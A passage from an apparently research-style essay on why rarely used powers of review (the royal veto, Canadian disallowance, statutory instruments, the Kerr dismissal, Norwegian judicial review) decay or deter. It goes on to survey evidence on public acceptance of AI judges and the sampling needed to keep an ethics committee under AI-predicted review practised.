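Some constitutional powers remain in force long after their last use. No British monarch has refused to approve a bill since 1708, and Canada's federal government has not cancelled a provincial law since 1943. American judges who seldom hold trials, by contrast, still rule on motions every week.

These powers may go unused because they have decayed, so that the people who hold them no longer know how to use them, no longer dare to, or could not get others to obey. Or they may go unused because they deter people so well that nobody gives cause to use them. The political scientist Carl Friedrich, in *Man and His Government* (1963), called this second possibility the rule of anticipated reactions. People who expect a veto change their plans in advance, as divorcing couples do when they settle on the terms a judge would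 probably order.

### Why counting vetoes is not enough

In an invented example, ministers make 1,000 regulations a year and would like 50 of them to include something that parliament dislikes. A minister gains one point if such a regulation survives and loses four if parliament rejects it. If *r* is the chance of rejection, the minister will make the regulation if 1 − *r* is greater than 4*r*, which is true when *r* is below 20%.

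| Chance that parliament rejects a disliked regulation | Disliked regulations that ministers make | Rejections a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 0 |
| 10% | 50 | 5 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

Parliament rejects nothing in the first row because it approves everything, and nothing in the last row because ministers never propose anything it would reject. A parliament that rejects a few proposals a year may even have less influence than one that rejects none.

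Ministers also act on how likely they think parliament is to reject a certain kind of regulation, and their estimate may be out of date. If a parliament that used to reject half of such regulations loses the will to reject any, ministers who haven't noticed will keep holding back. A power of review can therefore decay while people still expect parliament to use it, and nobody finds out until someone tests it.

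The middle column of the table distinguishes decay from anticipation, so researchers have to look at what people propose. Provocative proposals that meet no resistance suggest decay, while proposals that people drop or change for fear of a veto suggest anticipation. *Anticipating unilateralism* (2020) gives an American example of anticipation. In 1942 President Roosevelt threatened to control farm prices on his own if Congress did not change the law that exempted them from price controls. Congress gave in, so anyone who counted only the president's unilateral acts would miss the episode. In many other cases, though, Congress did not legislate despite the threat, and the president acted alone.

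### The royal veto and Canada's disallowance power

The last royal veto was in March 1708, when Queen Anne refused her assent to a bill to organise a militia in Scotland. A French fleet was bringing the exiled Stuart claimant to the Scottish coast, and her ministers feared that the militia might join him. She refused on their advice, so the veto did not overrule her government.

For another century politicians planned around the veto. In 1801 the prime minister, William Pitt, wanted to let Catholics sit in parliament. George III made it known that he would never agree, and Pitt resigned without introducing a bill. By 1829 the threat of a veto had lost much of its force, and George IV reluctantly approved the same reform after his ministers offered to resign. In 1913 and 1914 opponents of Irish home rule urged George V to refuse assent, and he seriously considered it before approving the bill.

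No bills were vetoed throughout this period. At first the veto still had an effect because people anticipated its use, but later it had hardly any. People seem to have stopped accepting the veto before kings lost the will to use it. Once governments depended on elected majorities, a king who vetoed a bill risked losing his ministers and finding nobody else who could govern, which made him less willing to act. Declining competence hardly contributed, because refusing a bill takes little skill.

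Canada's disallowance power declined more visibly. Under the constitution of 1867, the federal government can cancel any provincial law within a year of receiving it. ABlawg (2024), a Canadian law blog, cites counts by the legal scholar Richard Albert that show the government disallowed 65 laws between 1867 and 1896, 31 between 1896 and 1920, and 16 between 1920 and 1943, or roughly 2.2, 1.3 and 0.7 a year. (The article gives a total of 121, nine more than the sum of these figures.) The Supreme Court of Canada confirmed that the power was fully intact five years before the government last used it, against an Alberta law from the Second World War that stopped enemy aliens and Hutterites, a religious minority, from buying land.

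Albert uses Canada as a leading example of constitutional desuetude, in which a provision stays in the text of a constitution but loses its force because politicians have knowingly left it unused for a long time and have publicly rejected it. The public rejection matters as much as the disuse, since a power that nobody has had reason to use keeps its force. Politicians who keep declaring that they would never use a power are in effect amending the constitution without changing its text.

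Provinces have passed laws that the federal government opposed, so anticipation of disallowance alone does not explain why the power goes unused. In 2019 Quebec banned teachers, police officers and some other public employees from wearing religious symbols at work. The federal government objected, and some people asked whether it could disallow the law, but it left the matter to the courts. This is strong evidence that the power has decayed. Here too acceptance probably failed first, as Canadians came to see it as improper for a rival government to cancel a provincial law. The courts also offered a less provocative way to challenge such laws, especially after Canada adopted a charter of rights in 1982. Nobody suggests that federal lawyers lost the ability to review provincial laws.

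A determined federal government could still try to disallow a law, and the courts might uphold the disallowance, so the claim that the power has lapsed through disuse is a judgement about what politicians will do rather than a legal certainty. A similar British power survived 24 years of disuse. An act of 1998 lets UK ministers block a bill of the Scottish Parliament, and they first did so in January 2023, to stop a bill on gender recognition. The Scottish government challenged the decision in court and lost. Ministers had never renounced the power, and the act set conditions that a judge could check.

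### Regulations that MPs almost never reject

The order that blocked the Scottish bill was a statutory instrument, meaning rules that ministers make under powers granted by an act of parliament. *Why MPs need our proposals to reform the delegated legislation system* (Fowler, 2023) points out that MPs never debated a motion to annul it. This is normal. *The Legislative Process*, a 2018 report by the House of Lords Constitution Committee, cites the Hansard Society, which researches parliament, as finding that the two Houses had rejected 16 of more than 169,000 instruments since 1950. That count predates the tax credits vote of 2015.

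Instruments under the "affirmative" procedure need a vote of approval, usually in both Houses. Those under the "negative" procedure take effect without a vote, but either House can annul them within 40 days. The House of Commons last annulled one in 1979. (An official list in Hansard for 6 March 2002, the record of parliamentary proceedings, shows MPs voting down a change to the immigration rules in 1982 and a draft railway order in 1996, but neither was an ordinary statutory instrument.)

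Even the 1979 annulment was an accident. The instrument had ended price controls on paraffin, which many poor households burned for heat. The Deputy Speaker asked those in favour of annulling it to shout "Aye", heard no opposing shouts in time, and declared the motion carried. Government members protested that they had shouted "No", but he ruled that they were too late (Hansard, 24 October 1979). The minister blamed "procedural confusion" (Hansard, 29 October 1979). Two days later, the government made a new order with the same effect (Hansard, 31 October 1979), and paraffin prices stayed uncontrolled throughout.

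The last use of a power is therefore a poor guide to when it stopped working. Lists of past uses also disagree. *End-of-session SI debate spree highlights shortcomings of scrutiny process* (Fox and Fowler, 2021) lists six negative instruments that MPs have rejected since 1946, four of them in 1951. The official list has none from 1951 and several that Fox and Fowler leave out, and the two agree only on 1953 and 1979. The officials who compiled the official list warned that nobody had gathered the information systematically until recently.

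How MPs spend their time says more about the present state of the power. In the session of 2019 to 2021, ministers laid 904 negative instruments before parliament. MPs asked to debate 13 of them and got to debate eight, five of those after the 40 days had run out. Vangimalla and West (2022), in *Living on a prayer (motion)*, measured every debate on such legislation in that session:

| Median length of debate | Negative instruments | Affirmative instruments |
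|---|---|---|
| House of Commons | 70 minutes | 20 minutes |
| House of Lords | 76 minutes | 46 minutes |

MPs and peers spent the least time on the debates they were obliged to hold. In the Commons, 37 of the debates on affirmative instruments, which must be debated, were over within ten minutes. Vangimalla and West suggest that members look harder at instruments they want to debate. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because negative instruments are debated only if somebody objects to them, and contentious rules take longer to discuss. Still, reviewers who are sent a random sample of mostly routine cases may spend just as little time on them.

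The will to act failed first in the Commons. The governing party usually has a majority, so rejecting a regulation would require its MPs to vote against their own ministers. The government also controls the timetable and can decline to schedule a debate. MPs who know the result is settled have little reason to study the regulations, and whips have trouble finding anyone to do it. The Hansard Society's chair, a former Chief Whip, recalled in PoliticsHome's *Parliament needs more effective procedures for scrutiny of Statutory Instruments* (2024) that it was a struggle in the late 1990s to persuade 17 members to serve on each committee. She asked how often whips had "pressganged" MPs into debating subjects they knew nothing about. The Hansard Society calls these committees "pointless". If MPs have become less able to assess regulations, that is probably a result of the power's disuse rather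 than its cause.

Ministers may still drop some rules privately because they expect opposition from their own MPs, and there would be no public record of those decisions. But the Constitution Committee concluded that without "a genuine risk of defeat" and with no chance to amend the rules, parliament was doing little more than rubber-stamping.

Committees with no veto have sometimes had more effect. In 2018 parliament set up a process in which one committee from each House examined proposed negative instruments connected with Brexit and could recommend the stricter affirmative procedure. By mid-November the Lords committee had recommended this for six of 61 instruments and the Commons committee for 11 of 68, many of them the same ones. The government had accepted four of the Lords committee's recommendations and six of the Commons committee's, and had refused none. This conceded little, since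 the affirmative procedure in the Commons often means a 20-minute debate, but the government did respond to people who read the documents and gave an opinion.

### The House of Lords and tax credits

Members of the unelected House of Lords have kept more of the skill that MPs seem to lack. Since 2003 one of their committees has examined the merits of the statutory instruments that come before both Houses, and the Cabinet Office's *Strathclyde Review* (2015) credits the Lords with considerable expertise in this work. Peers have the same power as MPs to reject these instruments but have rarely used it. The Leader of the House said that peers had "every right" to vote on such legislation but by convention did not (Hansard, 28 June 1995).

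That was an exaggeration, because peers had forced votes before. Between 1955 and 2014 they voted on more than 50 motions that would have blocked an instrument, often knowing that the motion would fail. Parallel Parliament's *Statutory Instruments* (2015) lists rejections on 18 June 1968, 22 February 2000 and 28 March 2007, and there was another in 2012. The rejections in 2000 came three months after most hereditary peers lost their seats. Their removal made the House easier to defend and may have made its members bolder.

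On 26 October 2015 the Lords considered regulations to cut tax credits, a benefit for people on low incomes. The Commons had approved them by 325 votes to 290. Peers voted against rejecting them outright by 310 to 99, but voted 289 to 272 to withhold approval until the government produced a plan to protect existing claimants for at least three years. They had never before declined to consider an instrument in this way. In Parallel Parliament's *Statutory Instruments* (2016), the government said that the cuts were worth £4.4 billion and that the vote "broke new ground". The power worked, as the government soon abandoned the cuts.

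The prime minister, David Cameron, responded the next day by asking Lord Strathclyde, a former Leader of the House of Lords, to review its powers. Strathclyde reported within two months and offered three options. Parliament could take the Lords out of the process altogether, peers could write down strict limits on their own veto, or a new law could let the Commons overrule the Lords with a second vote. He recommended the new law.

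Strathclyde listed "less collective memory" of the convention among the causes of the crisis. That is a plausible effect of rare use, since a peer who joined in 2013 had never seen the House reject an instrument. But politicians' accounts of the convention also changed depending on who was in power. Strathclyde himself had declared it dead in 1999, when his party was in opposition.

In late 2016 the government decided not to legislate for the time being, but warned that it would if the Lords voted down more instruments that the Commons had approved. In the House of Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee's *Joint response to the Government Response to the Strathclyde Review* (2016), three Lords committees complained of the government's threatening tone. They also argued that the review should have examined parliament's control over ministers rather than one House's power over the other.

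Peers have been cautious since. In February 2026 they voted 295 to 62 against blocking new public order regulations, according to Church in Parliament's *Votes* (2026). Some of them no doubt supported the regulations. But the government's warning suggests another reason, besides decay and successful deterrence, why a power might go unused. Its holders may be anticipating how others would react if they used it. Acceptance of the Lords' veto was always conditional because the House is unelected, and peers keep the veto partly by not using it. An ethics committee that depends on a hospital's management for its budget could become cautious about using its powers for a similar reason.

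In 2000, a commission chaired by Lord Wakeham had proposed a version of Strathclyde's remedy for the opposite reason. It argued that if the Lords could only delay an instrument and make MPs vote again, peers could use the power without causing a crisis, which would "actually strengthen" their influence. The same reasoning could apply to a committee whose refusal stops a study for good. Its members may be more willing to send a doubtful study back for a second look than to forbid it, and people are less likely to resent a power they see used regularly. But if the veto is weak, the Commons could get into the habit of overruling the Lords without reading their objections.

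Peers may also spend less time on this work. In April 2026, a Lords committee proposed a trial 60-minute limit on chamber debates on delegated legislation, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 23rd April 2026* (2026). More than half of the Lords' debates on negative instruments in the 2019–21 session lasted longer than that.

### The dismissal of Australia's government

Peers had rejected statutory instruments before they rejected the tax credit cuts, but in 1975 a Governor-General of Australia, who represents the monarch there, dismissed a prime minister for the first time. The 1901 constitution allowed this because ministers hold office only as long as the Governor-General wishes. At the state level, the governor of New South Wales had dismissed the premier in 1932.

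In October 1975 the Australian Senate, which the opposition controlled, refused to pass the government's budget unless the prime minister, Gough Whitlam, called an election. He refused, and the government was weeks from running out of money. On 11 November the Governor-General, Sir John Kerr, dismissed Whitlam and appointed the leader of the opposition, Malcolm Fraser, who got the budget through the Senate that afternoon and called an election.

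Whitlam had believed that Kerr would act only on his prime minister's advice, as Governors-General usually did, while Kerr believed that he had a duty to resolve the deadlock. Both views had respectable legal support, and no federal government had been dismissed in 74 years, so there was no federal precedent to show either man that he was wrong. Kerr later explained that he gave Whitlam no warning because Whitlam might have asked the Queen to remove him first. A reviewer with secure tenure could have threatened to act and might then not have needed to. Because Kerr feared for his post, he could not use the threat of dismissal to influence Whitlam, and could only dismiss him without warning or leave him in office.

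Officials obeyed Kerr and took their instructions from Fraser, although the House of Representatives passed a motion of no confidence in Fraser the same day. In December voters gave Fraser's coalition 91 of the 127 seats. But many of Whitlam's supporters never accepted the dismissal as legitimate. Protesters followed Kerr to public events, and he left office early, in 1977. Although the power had long gone unused, Kerr was still willing to use it and, with advice from the Chief Justice, competent enough to carry out the dismissal. But the long disuse had damaged the shared understanding of when a Governor-General might act.

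The cases of 1975 and 2015 count against a simple theory that the first use of a dormant power will fail, since Whitlam lost his office and the British government dropped its tax credit cuts. In both countries, officials and courts knew the law and would have enforced it, whereas a hospital's management could ignore its ethics committee much more quietly. The two cases are also a biased sample. Kerr and the peers acted because they thought they could succeed, and it is unknown what would have happened if the monarchs and ministers who decided not to risk it had acted too.

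### Norway's return to constitutional review

Judges can revive a power after decades of restraint, as Norway's Supreme Court did. The country's constitution dates from 1814, and its Supreme Court was the second in the world to review whether legislation is constitutional, according to *Norway's Constitution in a Comparative Perspective*. Bårdsen, a justice of that court, traces the practice from a judgment in 1866 to its revival in the Kløfta case of 1976.

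In between, the power nearly fell out of use. In the 1920s and 1930s, politicians on the left attacked judicial review as a weapon of the propertied classes, and the court set aside a statute only if it obviously contradicted the constitution. After the Second World War, Norwegians broadly agreed on building a welfare state, and judges, reluctant to obstruct an elected parliament, almost never found a law unconstitutional. By the 1970s, many legal scholars regarded the power as a dead letter, according to the encyclopedia article *Judicial review in Norway*.

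The Kløfta case concerned landowners whose land the state had taken for a road. The constitution promised them full compensation, but a recent statute limited it. By nine votes to eight, the judges read the statute narrowly so that it would comply with the constitution. They also said they would be strictest when reviewing laws that affect personal freedom and most deferential about how parliament and the government divide their powers. Property and other economic rights would fall in between.

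The court became bolder over the following decades. Chief Justice Carsten Smith presented Norway as a "European pioneer" in a London lecture, *Judicial review of parliamentary legislation* (2000). In 2010 the court held a retrospective tax on shipping companies unconstitutional, and in 2015 parliament wrote the power of review into the constitution.

In Norway, acceptance of judicial review had weakened first, and then the judges had lost the will to use it. They probably remained competent to do so, because the Supreme Court also hears ordinary appeals. Its judges interpreted statutes and weighed legal arguments all year, so they only needed to resume one part of their work. Members of an ethics committee that almost never meets would have no such practice, unless their other work supplied it.

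The judges also had an earlier practice of review to return to. They could read the older judgments, which gave reasons, and remember that the whole court had resigned in 1940 when the German occupiers denied it the right to review their decrees. Their knowledge of this history was incomplete, however. Critics had long dismissed judicial review as an invention of conservative lawyers in the late nineteenth century, and scholars later showed that the court had been practising it since at least 1822. Danish judges had declared in the same interwar period that they could review legislation, but their Supreme Court did not find a statute unconstitutional until 1999, and Bårdsen considers constitutional review weaker there than in Norway. Norway's longer record may have helped its judges, but Bårdsen declines to explain the difference, and two countries are too few to prove it.

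The recovery could easily have failed, since one vote decided the Kløfta case. A committee that replaces all its members every five years might have no one left who wanted to revive its standards, and if its minutes were brief, new members would have little record of what those standards were.

### Powers that people chose not to use

Politicians and judges mostly gave up these powers knowingly. Peers had to decide how to vote on each of those 50 hostile motions. Members of an ethics committee under predicted review never see most applications, so they don't decide whether to veto them. The committee's veto could therefore lapse without anyone renouncing it or arguing that it should lapse. Albert's idea of desuetude doesn't fit this case well, because it requires politicians to reject a power publicly.

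Ministers, provinces and opposition leaders anticipated these vetoes, but they were also free to test them. They have their own ambitions, and sooner or later one of them tries something that the holder of the power might block. Quebec's law was such a test, and it showed that disallowance had decayed. A predictor that applies a committee's presumed limits does not try to exceed them, so using it won't show whether the committee would still enforce them.

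A rarely used power also gives a predictor even less to learn from than the decisions of Claude Code users, who approved nearly every prompt. A system that forecast approval for every statutory instrument since 1950 would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. A system trained on royal assent since 1708 would have predicted every decision correctly, but it would have no evidence of what a monarch would do with a bill to abolish elections. Defenders of the royal veto think it exists for cases like that.

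## Surveys of public trust and of judges' own views

Peers may keep their veto by seldom using it, but a court or committee under predicted review could lose public acceptance of its right to decide because people hardly ever deal with it or hear about it. Two theories of where this acceptance comes from have shaped much American research on courts, and they give different reasons for concern.

### Being heard and being seen

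The psychologist Tom Tyler argues that people accept decisions, even ones that go against them, if they think the procedure was fair, an idea researchers call procedural justice. In Tyler's account, people care whether they could state their case, whether the decision-maker was neutral and whether they were treated with respect. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents, and 804 of them again a year later. Those who thought the police and courts had treated them fairly were more likely to regard them as legitimate, and fair treatment mattered more than getting the result they wanted. Residents who regarded the police and courts as legitimate reported breaking fewer everyday laws, such as speed limits.

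A hearing can make a procedure seem fairer even when it comes too late to change the outcome. In a 1990 experiment, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley gave people a work target. Some could comment before the target was final, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who commented beforehand thought the procedure fairest, followed by those who commented afterwards, then those who could not comment. In Christiano's design, the human answer may arrive long after the system has acted, so even a late hearing might do some good, though almost nobody would get one.

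If Tyler is right, predicted review would cause the most resentment among people who lose without a hearing. It would not necessarily harm the committee itself, since the few researchers who still come before it might get a longer and more careful hearing than they used to. Much depends on whether everyone else blames the committee for decisions that a machine made in its name.

The political scientists James Gibson and Gregory Caldeira put more weight on exposure. Their positivity theory, set out in *Citizens, Courts, and Confirmations* (2009), starts from the finding that people who know more about courts tend to support them more. They argue that people who pay attention to a court also see its symbols, such as robes and columned buildings, and learn from them that judges differ from ordinary politicians. In a 2014 experiment, Gibson, Milton Lodge and Benjamin Woodson showed such symbols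 to some participants in a national survey and neutral images to others. People who were more disappointed with a Supreme Court ruling were normally more willing to challenge it, but this link disappeared among participants who had seen the symbols.

On this theory, a body that drops out of sight would lose support as people who remember it die or move away. But a court can be visible while deciding few cases. The US Supreme Court hears about 60 of the roughly 4,000 cases brought to it each year, and it is still the most famous court in the country. Reporters don't cover a hospital's ethics committee, so if it meets twice a year, few people will know it exists.

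The main doubt about Tyler's theory is whether fair treatment causes compliance. A 2017 review by Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep found good evidence that people who feel fairly treated comply more, but little evidence that changing how officials treat people changes their compliance. The link may exist because law-abiding people remember the police more kindly. Field trials have also had mixed results. Australian drivers thought better of the police when officers at roadside breath tests used a script meant to convey fairness and respect, but a similar script in Scotland lowered drivers' trust and satisfaction.

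A favourable outcome may also matter more than Tyler thought. In an experiment with 929 participants on AI systems that allocate resources, Pfeuffer found that it was the strongest predictor of whether people considered the system fair and accepted it. An AI predictor that approves nearly every study could therefore be popular with researchers whether or not anyone listens to them.

Positivity theory has a similar problem with cause and effect, because people who already like courts may be the ones who follow them. Exposure to a court's rulings can also reduce support for it. Brandon Bartels and Christopher Johnston reported in 2013 that Americans who disagreed with the general direction of the Supreme Court's rulings considered it less legitimate. Gibson himself later concluded that the Court had lost legitimacy through its 2022 ruling that ended the constitutional right to abortion. A body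 that rarely rules has fewer chances to lose support in this way.

### How people rate AI judges

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) tested whether people consider an AI judge less fair than a human one. In the first experiment, 1,710 Americans each read about a decision against a man named John Smith. He was denied a refund for a $2,500 camera, refused bail on a drug charge, or given the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether anyone could understand how the decision was made. In the algorithm's hearings, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words. Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

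They rated it 0.47 points lower when an algorithm decided. A hearing raised the rating by 0.30 and an understandable decision by 0.31. A second experiment, with 5,086 people and only the bail case, gave similar results, with a gap of 0.58 points between human and AI. That is about a third of a standard deviation, a small to medium effect. These are the average ratings from the second experiment, worked out from the published regression:

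| | No hearing | Hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Human judge | 4.59 | 4.95 |
| AI judge | 4.08 | 4.30 |

Chen and colleagues stress that the gap can close. An AI judge who gave John a hearing and an understandable decision was rated about as well as a human judge who gave him neither. They suggest that courts could use AI to offer hearings where people now get none, which would benefit many claimants.

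When predictions replace a committee's review, they usually remove both the human decision-maker and the hearing. A researcher who once argued her case before the committee now gets a forecast, a change that corresponds to a drop from 4.95 to 4.08 in the table, or about half a standard deviation. It may also be hard to make the decisions understandable. In the experiments, understandable decisions came from a flowchart that anyone could follow to see how much each factor had counted. A language model can write plausible reasons for its forecast, but they may not reveal how it reached that forecast.

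The participants doubted the algorithm's competence more than its sympathy. Chen and colleagues estimated that beliefs about accuracy explained 29% of the gap and beliefs about thoroughness 27%. The belief that a human would better understand John's perspective explained 12%, and his feeling of having had a say explained 2%. These estimates depend on strong assumptions that can't be tested with the data, but they suggest that people would accept AI judges more readily if they believed that AI judged well. There is growing evidence that it does. GPT-5 made no errors in the experiment in which Posner and Saran compared it with federal judges. But a predictor's accuracy shows only that it matches the committee's rulings, and a researcher whose application was refused may also want to know whether the refusal was right.

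*Worse Than Human?* (2022), a study of American consumers, found that people often chose an algorithm over a human decision-maker, especially if it offered them some benefit. Relative costs and benefits influenced them more than relative accuracy did. They also tended to stay with whichever decision-maker they had at the start, so if a hospital made its predictor the default, few researchers might ask for anything else. In two Japanese studies, of 1,384 and 596 people, Fujita and Watamura found that people's willingness to accept an AI judge depended partly on what the dispute was about. Chen and colleagues had found that the gap did not clearly differ between a camera refund and a prison sentence, but they compared only three cases.

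### Whether a human signature or an appeal closes the gap

Many institutions would respond to these worries by adding a human at the end of the process. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, which reports two experiments with 7,651 participants who rated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. A human made some of the decisions, an algorithm made others, and in the rest a human consulted the algorithm's recommendation before making the final decision. The researchers also varied whether the human's review was thorough or brief, according to a notice of the same title in the Dutch law journal NJB about a talk on the research.

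Putting a human in charge closed the gap, even when that person barely looked at the case. It closed completely among white participants and conservatives but only partly among Black liberals. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a faulty algorithm look legitimate. Green had made a similar argument about government policies, and these experiments are some of the best evidence for it.

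The surveys also suggest that public opinion won't do much to keep reviewers attentive. In an article on the American Arbitration Association's AI system, Quinn Emanuel dismisses the fear that arbitrators will rubber-stamp its drafts, and predicts that they will be especially vigilant because they know they are part of an important experiment. That may be true of the first few awards, but if the parties are as satisfied with a quick signature as with a careful review, they will give arbitrators little reason to stay vigilant once the novelty wears off.

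Under predicted review there is usually no signature, though people may still have a right of appeal. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, measured how much such a right is worth to people. They asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between pairs of hiring systems with randomly assigned features. Each person made eight choices. The table gives the average effect of each feature on the chance that people chose a system:

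| Feature of the hiring system | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | +28.5 |
| A human makes the final decision, instead of AI alone | +27.2 |
| A human looks again after a rejection, if the applicant asks | +15.6 |
| The applicant can ask for a human from the start | +12.9 |
| The applicant gets a meaningful explanation | +12.8 |
| An independent auditor checks the system for bias | +6.8 |

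A right of appeal to a human had a little over half the effect of a human decision. If their effects add up, a right of appeal and the option of choosing a human decision-maker from the start would together have roughly the same effect as a human decision.

Wang and colleagues found that job seekers valued an appeal about the same whether the system wrongly rejected 10% or 30% of qualified applicants. This suggests that people don't value appeals only for correcting mistakes, since they would then value them more in a system that makes more mistakes. A hospital therefore shouldn't assume that a very accurate predictor makes a right of appeal unnecessary. The experiment probably overstates how much people value appeals, though, because the job seekers read that an appeal was available but not how often it worked, and it took them no time or effort.

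None of these experiments asked about decisions based on a prediction of what a particular court or committee would decide. The closest, *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2022), asked 1,598 people about government decisions based on algorithmic predictions in policing, school admissions and refugee placement. They thought the procedure was fairest when a human was closely involved in using the prediction, and least fair when the machine decided alone. But those predictions were about matters such as where crime would occur, not what an official would decide.

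People might accept a forecast of a court's ruling more readily than an ordinary algorithm's decision, because the forecast carries some of the court's authority. They might also resent it more, because a judge could have heard them but nobody asked her to. An experiment could test this by giving everyone the same refusal and describing it to some as a committee's ruling, to others as an AI system's own judgement, and to the rest as an AI system's forecast of the committee's ruling.

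Surveying people who have lost real cases would be better still. The participants in all these studies judged invented cases or hypothetical systems, and even the job seekers had nothing at stake. Parties who lost before the association's AI arbitrator could be surveyed, but it has no known awards.

### What judges say about their own work

Judges know more directly what losing parties want, but they also have an interest in believing that only they can provide it. *AI-Curiosity on the Bench*, by Solovey, Flanagan and Chen, reports on three hour-long focus groups held in 2025 with 12 British judges, including five of the 12 justices of the UK Supreme Court.

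One judge described trials in a way close to Tyler's theory. The judge thought a trial brings a kind of catharsis, so that the loser can go away saying "I had a fair hearing. I understand why I lost." Other judges doubted that AI could reason as judges do. One objected that a system that works by prediction is not thinking its way to a judgment, and Solovey and her colleagues compare this objection with Hart's disagreement with Holmes.

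The judges did not want a human in every case. They distinguished between a £500 dispute over a used car and a decision to take children from their parents. One pointed out that people make roughly one and a half million small money claims each year and that the vast majority never reach a judge, so AI could resolve many of them. Claimants whose cases never reach a judge would not lose a hearing if AI decided their claims. One judge even thought that human involvement made sentencing for minor offences worse because personal preferences influenced the sentence.

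Several of the judges feared that junior judges who use AI to generate model answers would never learn to criticise its output, and that judges who rely on summaries would stop coming across documents that don't fit. They also raised the recruitment problem that Crootof had foreseen. "If the job becomes horrible to do, no one will do it," one said. High Court judges usually take a large pay cut when they join the bench, and are drawn partly by the intellectual challenge.

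American judges express some of the same fears. A federal judge and researchers at Northwestern University surveyed a random sample of 502 federal judges in December 2025 for *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026). Only 112 judges (22%) responded, six of them appeals judges. The margin of error is therefore about nine percentage points, even if the judges who replied were typical.

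Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) found that more than 60% of the judges had used an AI tool in their work, most commonly for legal research. But only 22% used one at least weekly, and 38% had never used one. Overall, the judges were about evenly split between optimism and concern. Magistrate judges, who handle much of the preliminary work in federal cases, were more often optimistic (47% to 30%), while district judges, who preside over the trials, were slightly more often concerned (48% to 41%).

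The survey had no question about losing skills, so the judges who raised the issue did so unprompted. One feared "atrophying judicial skills" if AI replaced legal research and analysis. Another wrote that unless the aim is to replace judges, they and their clerks need "a diet of research and analysis". Several others worried instead about students, lawyers and clerks, and one pointed out that undergraduates in 2025 will be law clerks by 2030.

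*Reimagining justice* (Butler, 2026) reports similar warnings from a webinar with Maritza Dominguez Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, and the law professor Amy Cyphert. The article lists "cognitive deskilling", bias and lost public trust among the deeper risks of AI in courts. Its publisher, Thomson Reuters, sells AI tools to lawyers. Cyphert feared that young lawyers who let AI draft and research for them might skip part of their education. Braswell forbids her clerks to hand over core functions or judgement to AI, but she uses it herself to turn legal language into plain words when speaking to people without a lawyer. If Tyler is right, that should make her court more legitimate, because people who lose will at least understand why.

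Both speakers opposed requiring judges to disclose their use of AI, because a requirement might discourage judges from learning about it. They preferred that judges explain their use voluntarily. South Africa's judiciary, by contrast, is reportedly considering such a requirement.

The focus groups and the survey record what judges fear. None of this evidence measures whether any judge has lost skill, and nearly all of these judges still decide a full caseload themselves.

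### From a rating to compliance years later

Participants in the fairness experiments gave each rating within minutes of receiving a short story about a stranger. These ratings are good evidence of first reactions, because random assignment rules out most other explanations. They are much weaker evidence of whether people will obey a body that has rarely met in ten years.

Even studies that follow people for longer leave doubts. Tyler interviewed people again after a year, but relied on their own accounts of their behaviour. Raymond Paternoster and colleagues (1997) had records of reoffending by men whom the Milwaukee police had arrested for domestic assault. Men who felt that the police had treated them fairly were less likely to assault their partners again. But the men were not randomly assigned to fair or unfair treatment, so calmer men may have been both treated better during the arrest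 and less likely to reoffend.

People also go along with systems that they consider illegitimate. Wang and colleagues asked their job seekers to rate, from 1 to 5, the legitimacy of AI hiring and their own willingness to apply to employers who use it. Willingness averaged 3.24 and legitimacy 2.85. About 8% doubted that AI hiring was legitimate but intended to apply anyway, probably because they needed a job. Similarly, Australian officials obeyed the Governor-General in 1975 although many citizens never accepted what he had done. If a hospital receives no complaints about its predictor, researchers may be satisfied with it or may have nowhere else to go.

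Attitudes will change as people get used to AI. One of the British judges imagined a society in which AI had made most other decisions for 15 years, and thought people might then accept it even in cases about children. Experience could also turn people against it, as the Dutch benefits scandal may have done. A survey from 2026 can't show which will happen, but asking the same questions every few years would at least show which way attitudes are moving.

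Surveys of the public may also sample the wrong people. Most people will never hear about an ethics committee's refusal, which takes effect only if the hospital's managers enforce it. Nobody seems to have surveyed such managers. Hospitals' files may be more informative than surveys, because they record which refusals managers enforced and which studies went ahead anyway.

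## Tests of ways to keep reviewers practised and independent

If the public is content with a quick human signature, a hospital can't rely on complaints to learn that its ethics committee has stopped paying attention. It has to check for itself and give members enough practice to stay capable. It could send them a random sample of cases, have them decide before they see the prediction, plant test cases or run drills. Airports, airlines and hospitals already use some of these methods with their staff. Nobody seems to have tested them on a body that has lost most of its caseload to a predictor, so the evidence here also comes from other kinds of work.

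### What a random sample can measure

Christiano's coin flip gives reviewers a random sample of cases. If they rule without seeing the prediction, so that their rulings are not contaminated decisions, the sample also shows how often they would disagree with the system. If the true rate of disagreement is *d* and the reviewers decide *n* sampled cases, the 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(*d*(1 − *d*)/*n*)

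For reviewers who would disagree 10% of the time, this gives:

| Sampled cases | Margin of error | Time needed at 40 cases a year | Time needed at 2,000 cases a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | ±9 points | 1 year | 1 week |
| 100 | ±6 points | 2.5 years | 18 days |
| 1,000 | ±2 points | 25 years | 6 months |

To detect decay, the hospital also has to notice when the rate changes. Suppose disagreement rises from 10% to 15%. For an 80% chance of detecting the rise, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of cases needed in each period is about:

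7.85 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) / 0.05² ≈ 680

The 7.85 follows from the 80% and the 5%. A committee that decides 40 cases a year needs 17 years to collect 680 cases for the first period and another 17 for the second. If it compared one year with the next, it would detect the rise about one time in ten. It could collect 680 cases in a year by deciding a third of its 2,000 applications, but it would lose much of the time the predictor was supposed to save. Detecting a jump to 30% would take only about 60 cases in each period.

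Rare disasters are even harder to measure. If reviewers check *n* approvals at random and find no dangerous studies, the true share of dangerous studies could still be as high as about 3/*n*. Ruling out a share above one in 1,000 therefore requires 3,000 checks that find no dangerous studies, which would take 75 years at 40 checks a year.

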